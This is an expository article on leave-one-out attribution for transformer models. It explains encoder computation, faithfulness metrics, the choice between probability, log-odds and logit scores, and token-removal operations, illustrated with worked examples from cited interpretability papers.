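# Leave-one-out and activation-difference attribution in transformers

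## What a transformer encoder computes and what attribution asks

Leave-one-out attribution is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An analyst removes one piece of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. That change is the piece's attribution score, and the analyst repeats the process for every piece. In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Researchers now apply the method to transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, but the idea is older. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews about six months before the first transformer appeared.

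The method is simple but slow, so much later research has tried to find or approximate the same numbers using the vectors that a transformer computes before producing its answer. Judging how well these shortcuts work requires some knowledge of what those vectors are.

### One film review through an encoder

An encoder is a transformer that turns a whole text into vectors at once, with every token able to influence every other. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). Researchers often use it to test attribution methods. For example, a BERT model can be fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its input might be the one-line review "a clever blend of fact and fiction.", which comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando,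 Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022).

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so common words stay whole and rare ones break into parts. This review becomes eight tokens, including the full stop. The software adds a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator token at the end.

Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers (in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes). This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and, when the input is a pair of sentences, one for the sentence it belongs to. The position vector is needed because the attention step that follows ignores token order. As a side effect, deleting "clever" to measure its attribution also moves "blend" one place to the left and changes its vector, unless "blend" keeps its original position.

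The vectors now pass through twelve layers, all of the same design but with different learned weights. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer begins with self-attention, the mechanism that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the transformer. It runs in several parallel copies, or heads, of which BERT-base has twelve per layer. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token. For the token at position i it then computes

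αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, and d is the length of these vectors, 64 in BERT-base. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division by √d, long vectors would tend to produce large scores, and the softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. The attention output oᵢ is a weighted average of the value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

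The layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state that came in. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, the layer adjusts a token's vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. A feed-forward block expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back to 768. A second residual connection and a second normalization complete the layer.

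The feed-forward block and the normalization work on each position separately, so "clever" can affect the vector at the CLS position only through attention. However, attention weights do not necessarily measure the size of that effect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that most of an encoder's parameters are in the feed-forward blocks, which can strengthen or weaken whatever attention has mixed in. Removing a token also changes the other tokens' hidden states after the first layer. These produce new queries and keys in the second layer, so the attention weights change from then on.

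After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes the final hidden-state vector at the CLS position and multiplies it by a learned matrix with one row per class. (Some classifiers instead use the average of all tokens' final hidden states.) The multiplication gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2.0 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03.

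### What changes in a generative model

Generative language models use the same parts but restrict each position to drawing on itself and earlier positions. The network sets the match scores for later positions to minus infinity, so their softmax weights are zero. The final hidden state at the last position yields one logit for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that current models also normalize before each block, not after it. The attention formula is unchanged, so results about encoders often carry over.

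The idea of a single prediction does not carry over so easily to generative models, which predict one token at a time and add each token to the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", and so does "black" in the prompt. Which of them deserves the credit depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the next-token prediction given the text so far or the influence of the prompt. In an experiment with 120 questions and the model OLMoE-1B-7B, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution and the question only 25%. Someone who used those scores to measure the prompt's influence would underestimate it.

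Nguyen therefore asks analysts to state which score they explain, what they hold fixed and which tokens can receive credit. When the target is a whole answer, analysts usually change the prompt and recompute the probability of the original answer, which is a different experiment from letting the model write a new one.

### The leave-one-out score and its cost

Attribution asks how much each token of an input x contributed to one particular output f(x). The leave-one-out answer, in the form that You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give it, is

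scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f has to be a single number, and two choices are common. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) lists both a difference in the raw prediction score and a difference in probability, which can give the same token different attributions. "Without i" can also mean several things, since the analyst can delete the token, replace it with a mask token or hide it from attention. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the formula to images, with patches as tokens, and deletes each patch from the sequence.

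Suppose the model gives the film review a 0.97 probability of being positive, and 0.88 once "clever" is removed. The score of "clever" is then 0.09. Scores can also be negative. Li and colleagues found that erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" raised the likelihood their classifier gave to the correct label. The word scored −0.82 on their scale, which measures relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their classifier was a recurrent network, an older design that processes words in sequence, but the same formula works for transformers. Leave-one-out uses only inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their internals differ. This is largely why researchers use it as the reference for faster methods.

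Leave-one-out attribution takes n + 1 runs for a text of n tokens, one on the full text and one for each removal, so the short review needs nine. In a sample of 1,000 IMDB film reviews that Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used for their tests in *Normalized AOPC*, the median length was 132 words, so a typical review takes more than 130 runs. Each run also takes more computation as the text gets longer, because attention compares every token with every other. Doubling the length doubles the number of runs and roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic in each, so the total attention arithmetic grows about eightfold. Hardware can process many of the runs in parallel, which saves time but not computation. One set of runs serves every class, since each run returns all the probabilities.

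Methods that work from inside the network try to avoid most of this, and many of them start from an activation difference, a difference between two internal vectors. The name covers three comparisons:

- **A token and the rest of the input.** Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà measure how far the vector that one token supplies lies from the complete output of the attention block, and count a short distance as a large contribution.
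- **A run with the token and a run without it.** *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* sets one token's value vectors to zero inside a layer and compares the layer's new output with the old one.
- **The actual input and a reference input.** Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral input, such as a row of mask tokens, and pass the differences back to the input tokens.

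Only the comparison of runs with and without the token has the same form as the leave-one-out formula. The value-zeroing version matches it only loosely because it leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas removing the token would redistribute its weight among the remaining tokens.

### Faithfulness and deletion curves

Any such method ranks tokens, and a ranking can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions but would not show how the model reached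 its answers, so human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

The usual measurement is the deletion curve, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined for images in *RISE*. It plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed in order of their scores, highest first. A steep early drop, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a good ranking. For text, tokens are removed one at a time instead. You et al. also remove tokens in the opposite order, least relevant first. A good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible, and the gap between the two curves shows how well the scores separate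 relevant from irrelevant tokens.

A single number often stands in for the curve. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)]

Two measures related to this number are common in work on text. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the highest-ranked tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, and lower is better. Papers usually average both over a few cut-offs. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens.

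These scores do not compare well across models. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two small linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1.0. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The weights are the true contributions, so ranking the inputs by weight is perfectly faithful for both models. The first model still gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90, because the second depends on fewer inputs. The spread is wider in real classifiers. On the same dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be close to perfect for the first but rather poor for the second. Comparing methods on the same model and the same texts is much safer.

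For generated text, the plotted quantity has to cover a whole answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. It then rescales each curve to run from 1 to 0 and replaces each point with the lowest value so far. This makes curves easier to compare but hides any step at which removing a token raised the output.

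Deletion curves and leave-one-out scores are related but test different things. The first step of a deletion curve is the leave-one-out score of the top token. Every later step removes a group of tokens, and leave-one-out scores don't measure the effect of removing a group. So a method can estimate leave-one-out badly and still produce a good curve. On two sets of film reviews, You and colleagues found that some other rankings of BERT's tokens gave a wider gap between the two curves than the leave-one-out ranking did. Their main measure is the correlation between a method's scores and the leave-one-out scores, where 1 means an exact increasing linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. They use the curves as a secondary measure.

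Both measures share a weakness because a text with words removed is out-of-distribution for the model, so part of the change in output may come from the damage to the text rather than the loss of the word. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà cite evidence that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour attribution methods that work by perturbing the input, plausibly because the same damage affects both the attribution scores and the test.

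## What a change in probability measures

The leave-one-out formula subtracts one value of a model output from another, and the analyst has to choose which output to use. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class, but it can also be the log of that probability, its log-odds, or the class's logit. The choice determines whether scores from different texts are comparable, and it can change which token ranks highest.

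### Where the measures came from

The subtraction is older than its use on modern neural networks. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed it in 2008 as a way to explain any classifier that outputs probabilities, whatever its internal design. They compared p, the probability of a class given the full input, with p′, the probability of the same class when one feature of the input is unknown. (To simulate an unknown feature they averaged the prediction over the values it could have taken.) They offered three measures of the gap:

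difference of probabilities = p − p′

information difference = log₂ p − log₂ p′

weight of evidence = log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p′ / (1 − p′))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of the class. In the earlier example, removing "clever" lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.88, an information difference of 0.14 bits. The odds fall from about 32:1 to about 7:1, so the weight of evidence is 2.14 bits.

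Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues applied the weight of evidence to image classifiers in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017). This measure becomes infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, so they first replaced each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. This moves every probability slightly towards 1/K.

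Occlusion had by then already become a familiar technique for images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the network located the object itself or relied on its surroundings. Their maps involve no subtraction. Each point shows

P(correct class | image with the square at that position)

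and low values mark the regions on which the prediction depends. Subtracting each value from the probability for the uncovered photograph gives the leave-one-out score, which is the same map turned upside down. They also mapped the most probable label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same picture, the label changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

For text, Li and colleagues used a relative measure. Let S be the negative log-probability of the correct label on the full text, and S′ the same quantity after a word's erasure. The score is then

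(S′ − S) / S

The paper's printed equation has the opposite sign, but its tables give positive scores to words that the model depends on, as this version does. The score of −0.82 for "bonehead" therefore means that erasing the word removed 82% of S. Scores cannot fall below −1, but they have no upper limit. In the paper's bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, "masterpiece" had an average score of 104.

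Dividing by S inflates the scores of confident predictions, because their S is close to zero. A fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.88 scores 3.2, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.51 scores 0.32. The highest score in their plain recurrent network was only 8.3, and they took such gaps between networks as evidence that the bidirectional network was more sensitive to sentiment words. Some of the gap may come from the bidirectional network's more confident predictions.

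### The versions in use now

Current work uses five versions of this measure. In the table, z is the logit of the chosen class, and a prime marks a value after the token is removed. Logarithms from here on are natural, so one bit equals about 0.69 nats.

| Version | Score of the token |
|---|---|
| Probability | p − p′ |
| Log-probability | log p − log p′ |
| Log-odds | log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′)) |
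| Logit | z − z′ |
| Log-probability of a fixed response | the log-probability score summed over the response's tokens |

The first three are the 2008 measures under other names. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses the plain difference in probability for text classifiers, and Ferrando and colleagues give the same formula for a language model's next token.

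Log-odds have a simple expression in terms of logits:

log(p / (1 − p)) = z − log Σ exp(zⱼ), with the sum over all the other classes

With two classes, the right-hand side is one logit minus the other. This difference is the margin, and the probability is its sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

### Saturation and comparisons between texts

Suppose that removing a token lowers the margin by 2. If the margin was 6, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, which gives the token a probability score of 0.016. If the margin was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, which gives a score of 0.46 and flips the prediction. The second score is about thirty times the first, although the margin changed by the same amount. So a token with a probability score of 0.20 in one review does not necessarily carry more evidence than a token with a score of 0.05 in another.

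The cause is saturation, the flattening of the sigmoid and softmax functions near 0 and 1, where even large changes in the logits barely move the output. If the class's own logit changes by a small amount δ, the log-odds change by δ, the log-probability by (1 − p)δ and the probability by p(1 − p)δ. At p = 0.998, the log-probability and the probability each change by about 0.002δ. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the factor 1 − p for the related problem of tracing a prediction back to training examples, and finds that log-odds can preserve a signal that log-probability suppresses.

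Probability saturates near both 0 and 1, but log-probability saturates only near 1. This matters for language models because they often give the next token a low probability. If a removal cuts that probability from 0.02 to 0.002, the probability score is 0.018 but the log-probability score is 2.3.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂, measured against a reference in which both inputs are zero. When x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, their method credits x₁ with 0.5, the full rise from the sigmoid's value at zero. When both inputs are 100, x₁ gets only 0.25, even though it now adds twice as much to the logit. Leave-one-out does worse, giving both inputs a score of zero, because removing either one leaves a logit of 100 and the probability stays at practically 1. Leave-one-out on the logit would give each input a score of 100.

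Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the logit. This avoids saturation in the output function but not in earlier layers, so removing one of two duplicate tokens may still leave the logit unchanged.

Probability is the better measure when an analyst wants to know how much the outcome changed. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, as any tenfold drop in the odds does, but few users of a classifier would care about it. Log-odds are better for comparing texts and for averaging over a dataset, because an average of changes in probability mostly reflects the texts on which the model was unsure.

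### Rankings within one text

Within a single text, the probability, log-probability and log-odds scores all rank the tokens in the same order, because p is constant and each score rises as p′ falls. The token whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first. The relative score of Li and colleagues also gives this order, since it divides every log-probability score by the same number.

The raw logit can rank words differently from the probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a classifier with the classes positive, neutral and negative gives a review the logits 4, 1 and 1. Removing "blend" lowers all three logits by 2, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing "clever" raises only the neutral logit, from 1 to 4, which lowers the probability of the positive class from about 0.91 to 0.49.

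| Removed token | Logits (positive, neutral, negative) | Probability of positive | Probability score | Log-odds score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | | | |
| "blend" | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "clever" | 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 2.36 | 0 |

Attribution based on the logit ranks "blend" first, although removing it would not change the classifier's output, and assigns zero to the word whose removal almost halves the probability. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, shows why a change shared by all the logits has no effect on the probabilities. If every logit contains the same term s, e^s appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels.

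Both papers fix this by centring the scores, which means subtracting the average over all classes. In this example, "blend" then gets 2 − 2 = 0 and "clever" gets 0 − (−1) = 1, which restores the right order. Centring works less well for a language model with, say, 50,000 vocabulary entries. Raising the logit of one rival token by 3 could halve the probability of the original token, but it would move the average by only 0.00006. Log-odds avoid this problem because they weight each rival by the exponential of its logit.

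Still, it is reasonable to measure the logit, which reflects the evidence for a class before any comparison with other classes. Zintgraf and colleagues examined an elephant photograph for which the network's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps looked similar for the three classes, since the same features identify any elephant. The probability maps differed, and showed that the network had used the ears to distinguish between the classes. They also point out that a fall in probability can mean either weaker evidence for the class or stronger evidence for another one. Reporting the logit score alongside the probability score helps to distinguish these two cases.

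The three probability-based scales agree on how to rank tokens only for exact removal, which compares just two outputs, one before and one after. Methods that approximate removal from gradients pass through many intermediate points, and saturation at those points affects each scale differently. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, under several explanatory settings. The choice of setting, which includes the score to be explained, substantially changed the rankings. Even for exact removal, the scales space the tokens differently. A linear correlation with leave-one-out scores, such as the one You and colleagues report, therefore depends on which of the three scales is used, while a rank correlation does not.

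### Scoring a whole response

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the response's tokens, which is tiny for any long text. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.00003. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and most work on generated text uses them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage sᵢ in a context C as

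scoreᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where Q is the user's question and R is the model's original response. A score of 0.69, the logarithm of 2, means that the removal halves the probability of the response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a factor of two as their threshold for counting a passage as relevant, and find that only a few passages usually reach it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same log ratio to single prompt tokens, but treats the token as unknown instead of deleting it.

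A summed score does not show where in the response the change occurred. The score is 2.3 if a removal cuts the probability of one token, perhaps the name that answers the question, from 0.9 to 0.09, and 2.2 if it lowers the probability of each of a hundred tokens from 0.90 to 0.88. Cohen-Wang and colleagues narrow the target by scoring one chosen statement while holding the earlier part of the response fixed.

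Another option is to divide by the number of tokens, as *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) does for the steps that led an AI agent to an action. This makes short and long outputs easier to compare without changing the ranking for any one output. It also dilutes effects on single tokens. In a hundred-token output, the 2.3 for the name becomes 0.023.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds for a different reason. Their linear model, which predicts the effect of removing several passages at once, can output any number, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. For a long response, p is so small that log-odds and log-probability are almost equal. The two differ noticeably only for short answers that the language model is nearly certain to give.

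### Signs and the choice of class

A positive score means the token is evidence for the class, and a negative score means it is evidence against the class. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' images, a cockatoo's face is evidence for the label "cockatoo", but parts of its body are evidence against it, probably because they resemble a white wolf, the network's second-ranked class. Li and colleagues used negative scores to find errors. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". The network had apparently learned to associate the word with bad films and did not adjust for the context.

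When a model is confident in its prediction, probability scores can't be very negative. At p = 0.97, removing a token can raise the probability by at most 0.03, so scores can only range from −0.03 to 0.97. Log-odds scores don't have this limit. A probability map with hardly any negative scores may therefore reflect the scale more than the text.

Some analysts take absolute values because they only want to know which tokens matter. The two scales can then rank tokens differently, even though they agree when the signs are kept. Suppose that p is 0.90, that removing "clever" lowers it to 0.80 and that removing "dull" raises it to 0.98. Removing "clever" has the larger absolute effect on probability (0.10 against 0.08), but removing "dull" has the larger absolute effect on log-odds (1.69 against 0.81).

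Others discard negative scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets them to zero and divides the remaining scores by their sum. It then treats a passage as a source of the response if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages, and otherwise assumes that the model relied mainly on knowledge from training. With scores of 3, 1 and −2, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so only the first passage counts as a source. The third passage, which made the response less likely, gets the same label as a passage with no effect.

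The sign of a score also depends on which class is scored. An analyst who wants to explain a decision scores the predicted class. Li and colleagues scored the correct class, which differs from the predicted one only when the model is wrong, and then the scores show what moved the model away from the right answer. With two classes, switching the scored class reverses the sign of every score. Probability and log-odds scores keep their size, but log-probability scores can change in size. For example, when the probability of a positive review falls from 0.97 to 0.88, the log-probability score is 0.10 for the positive class and −1.39 for the negative class.

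With more classes, a token's probability scores across all classes still sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the removal. Harbecke and Alt require this of explanation methods in general, arguing that a positive score for every class would not help anyone understand the model. But this constraint can make the score for a single class misleading. In the three-class example, "clever" scores 0.42 for positive, −0.44 for neutral and 0.02 for negative. Removing it left the negative logit unchanged. The 0.02, which could be read as slight evidence for a negative review, arises because the removal shifted probability from both of the other classes to neutral.

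To find out why a model predicted one class rather than another, an analyst can subtract the token's score for the second class from its score for the first. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with pixel scores to find which pixels to erase from an 8 so that a digit classifier would label it a 3 or a 6.

### An effect with everything else in place

In *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, a feature's marginal effect is the difference between the prediction with the feature and the prediction without it, with all other features intact. A leave-one-out score is the marginal effect of one token on one output of one model when every other token of the text is present.

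The change in probability measures a token's effect given all the other tokens, not its effect alone. In the sigmoid example with two inputs of 100, either input alone pushes the probability to practically 1, so both score zero. A token can also score high despite having little effect alone. "Not" by itself is little evidence about a film, but removing it from "not bad" can change the predicted sentiment. Because each score depends on the other tokens, the scores need not add up to anything meaningful. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* also tests an incremental score, which adds the steps in order and measures each one's effect given only the earlier steps. A step that later steps make redundant can score high on this measure and near zero on leave-one-out.

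A high score also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the passages that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, leave-one-out should give that sentence a high score, while a search for support may find nothing. They suspected that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the passages that caused it do not support it, and found that a model checked its own statements better when it was shown the passages that caused them.

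The parts of an input that a person would consider important do not necessarily have high leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues therefore judge fast approximations by how well they recover the target model's own highest leave-one-out scores, not by agreement with human annotations. A part that produces a strong signal inside the network may not have a high score either. In one photograph that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

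## Ways of taking a token out of the input

The leave-one-out formula needs the model's output on the text "without i", but a transformer has no built-in way to represent a missing word. It computes an output from whatever vectors it receives, so the analyst has to choose what to put in the word's place. Zintgraf and colleagues credit Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who listed three options in 2008. The first is to label the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, which is impractical for a large network and produces a different model. The third, which they used, is to average the prediction over the feature's possible values.

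Work on transformers uses this average, usually called resampling or marginalization, and four cheaper operations:

| Operation | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A text that is one token shorter | Later tokens move one position to the left |
| Special token | A mask, unknown-word or padding token in the gap | The substitute has its own vector and takes part in attention |
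| Zero embedding | A position without a word vector | The position still takes part in attention |
| Blocked attention | The full text, with one token hidden from all positions | The other attention weights grow so that they still sum to one |
| Resampling | Many full texts, each with a different word in the gap | The score depends on a second model that proposes the words |

Scores from different operations are not interchangeable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* therefore recommends comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations.

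### Deleting, replacing and hiding

Deletion is the most literal reading of "without i". It shifts the later tokens and often breaks the grammar. For example, deleting "blend" from the earlier review leaves "a clever of fact and fiction." Replacement with a special token keeps the length and the positions, but the model then has to process the substitute. BERT is trained on mask tokens in pretraining, but not in ordinary fine-tuning for classification. For that reason, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compared padding and unknown-word tokens but not the mask token. They call the padding version "zero erasure" because padding is entry number zero in BERT's vocabulary.

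Setting a token's embedding to zero does not fully remove the token. BERT still adds the position vector, so the first layer receives a vector that encodes a position but no word. The layer computes a key and a value from this vector as it does from any other.

An analyst can also block attention to a token, without substituting another, by setting its entry in the attention mask to 0. The token then gets zero weight in every softmax. Entries between 0 and 1 make the mask continuous, so one can take derivatives with respect to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead of deleting tokens because deletion would change token positions and require retokenizing the text.

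In an encoder, blocking attention to a token in every layer is equivalent to deleting it while keeping the other tokens' original positions, because tokens affect one another only through attention. The hidden state at the CLS position is the same either way. A classifier that averages all final hidden states would still include the blocked token's state, unless the analyst also drops it from the average.

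Tokenizing the text again after an edit can change how it splits into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in DNA models, using a deletion test that replaces one nucleotide at a time with the letter N. HyenaDNA treats each nucleotide as a token, so its input stays at 513 tokens. DNABERT-2 uses tokens that can span several letters, so each N can change how the sequence splits. By the time every letter is an N, the input has broken up into single characters and has 514 tokens. DNABERT-2's deletion curve therefore reflects both the loss of evidence and the change in segmentation. The same can happen in ordinary text if the analyst edits characters instead of tokens.

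### Averaging over plausible replacements

Resampling fills the gap with real words and averages the results:

f(x without i) = Σ_w P(w | rest of x) · f(x with w in position i)

The sum runs over all possible words w, and P is the probability that w would appear in that position. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko simplified P to each value's overall frequency, regardless of the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues found this too crude for images, where a pixel depends strongly on its neighbours. They drew ten replacements for each patch from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels, and got maps that concentrated more closely on the object. Computing the map for one image took 20 to 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

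For text, a masked language model can supply P directly, since predicting a hidden word from its context is what BERT's pretraining teaches. Two groups built methods on this idea in 2020. Harbecke and Alt call theirs OLM, for occlusion and language modeling. They draw 100 replacements per word from BERT and subtract the average probability from the original one. In their notation, the relevance of word xᵢ for class c is

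r(xᵢ) = f_c(x) − Σ_w p_LM(w | x without i) · f_c(x with w in position i)

Input marginalization computes the same average but reports the weight of evidence instead of the difference in probability. The full sum would take more than 30,000 model runs per token, one for each vocabulary entry, so Kim and colleagues keep only words with a likelihood above 0.00001 and divide by the total likelihood of those words. Even so, both methods need far more model runs than ordinary leave-one-out, which needs one per token.

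Harbecke and Alt also propose a companion measure, OLM-S, which is the standard deviation of the predictions over the replacements. It doesn't depend on the original word, and shows how much the choice of word at that position could affect the prediction.

Resampling measures how much a word contributes compared with the words likely to appear in its place, whereas deletion measures the effect of removing it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In one of their examples, a negative review contains "bit" and "disappointing". Their method gives "bit" a negative score for the negative class, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Replacing "bit" with padding did not show this effect.

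A consequence follows from the formula. Suppose the language model gives the original word a probability of q. That share of the average equals f(x) itself, so the score becomes

r(xᵢ) = (1 − q) · [f(x) − average output over the other words]

If q is 0.95, the score cannot exceed 0.05, however heavily the classifier relies on the word. The score is therefore useful to an analyst who wants to know what information the word added to its context, but misleading to one who wants to know which tokens the network uses. Zintgraf and colleagues likewise note that a feature must be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours to score highly.

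### One review under three operations

Harbecke and Alt compare the operations on the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." A RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, correctly classified it as negative. The highest score that any token received depended heavily on the operation:

| Operation | Highest score in the sentence |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.00 |
| Resampling (OLM) | 0.76 |
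| Unknown-word token | 0.35 |

Deleting one token moved the model from near certainty that the review was negative to near certainty that it was positive. Replacing a single token with the unknown-word token never changed the prediction nearly as much.

The ranking changed too. "Forced" got a high score only from OLM and OLM-S. The replacements that BERT proposed for it show why:

| Replacement for "forced" | Times drawn (of 100) | Probability of negative |
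|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| wonderful | 2 | 0.0003 |

With "warm" or "wonderful" in front, the model called the review positive despite "condescending". The sixteen most frequent replacements account for 43 of the 100 draws, and their average probability of negative is about 0.55. Based on these words alone, "forced" would score about 0.45. Deletion gives it a low score because the rest of the sentence is negative enough without it. Both results describe the model correctly, but they differ because deleting a word and replacing it are different changes to the input.

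OLM and deletion also disagree on other inputs. The average correlation between their scores was 0.60 on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.52 on film reviews. It was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on CoLA is unsurprising, since deleting a word often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

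### The out-of-distribution objection

A text with a token deleted is out-of-distribution, which can distort both leave-one-out scores and deletion curves. Harbecke and Alt illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive but treats every ungrammatical text as negative. The scores would then depend on grammar regardless of what the words meant, because removing almost any word from a positive review would sharply lower the positive probability, while removing any word from a negative review would change nothing.

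Kim and colleagues give a milder example with a real classifier. The classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 bits in log-odds, which is more than "clever" received in the earlier example. The comma matters much less under resampling. Replacing it with "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it changes the average by about 0.001.

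Across 500 film-review sentences, input marginalization gave words that annotators had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, while padding gave them 0.175. This supports the claim that padding inflates the scores of unimportant tokens, although it relies on human judgements of which words should matter. Kim and colleagues also report a better deletion curve for input marginalization, with an area of 0.497 against 0.528 for padding. However, they drew that curve by replacing tokens with words sampled from BERT, which probably favours input marginalization because it uses the same operation.

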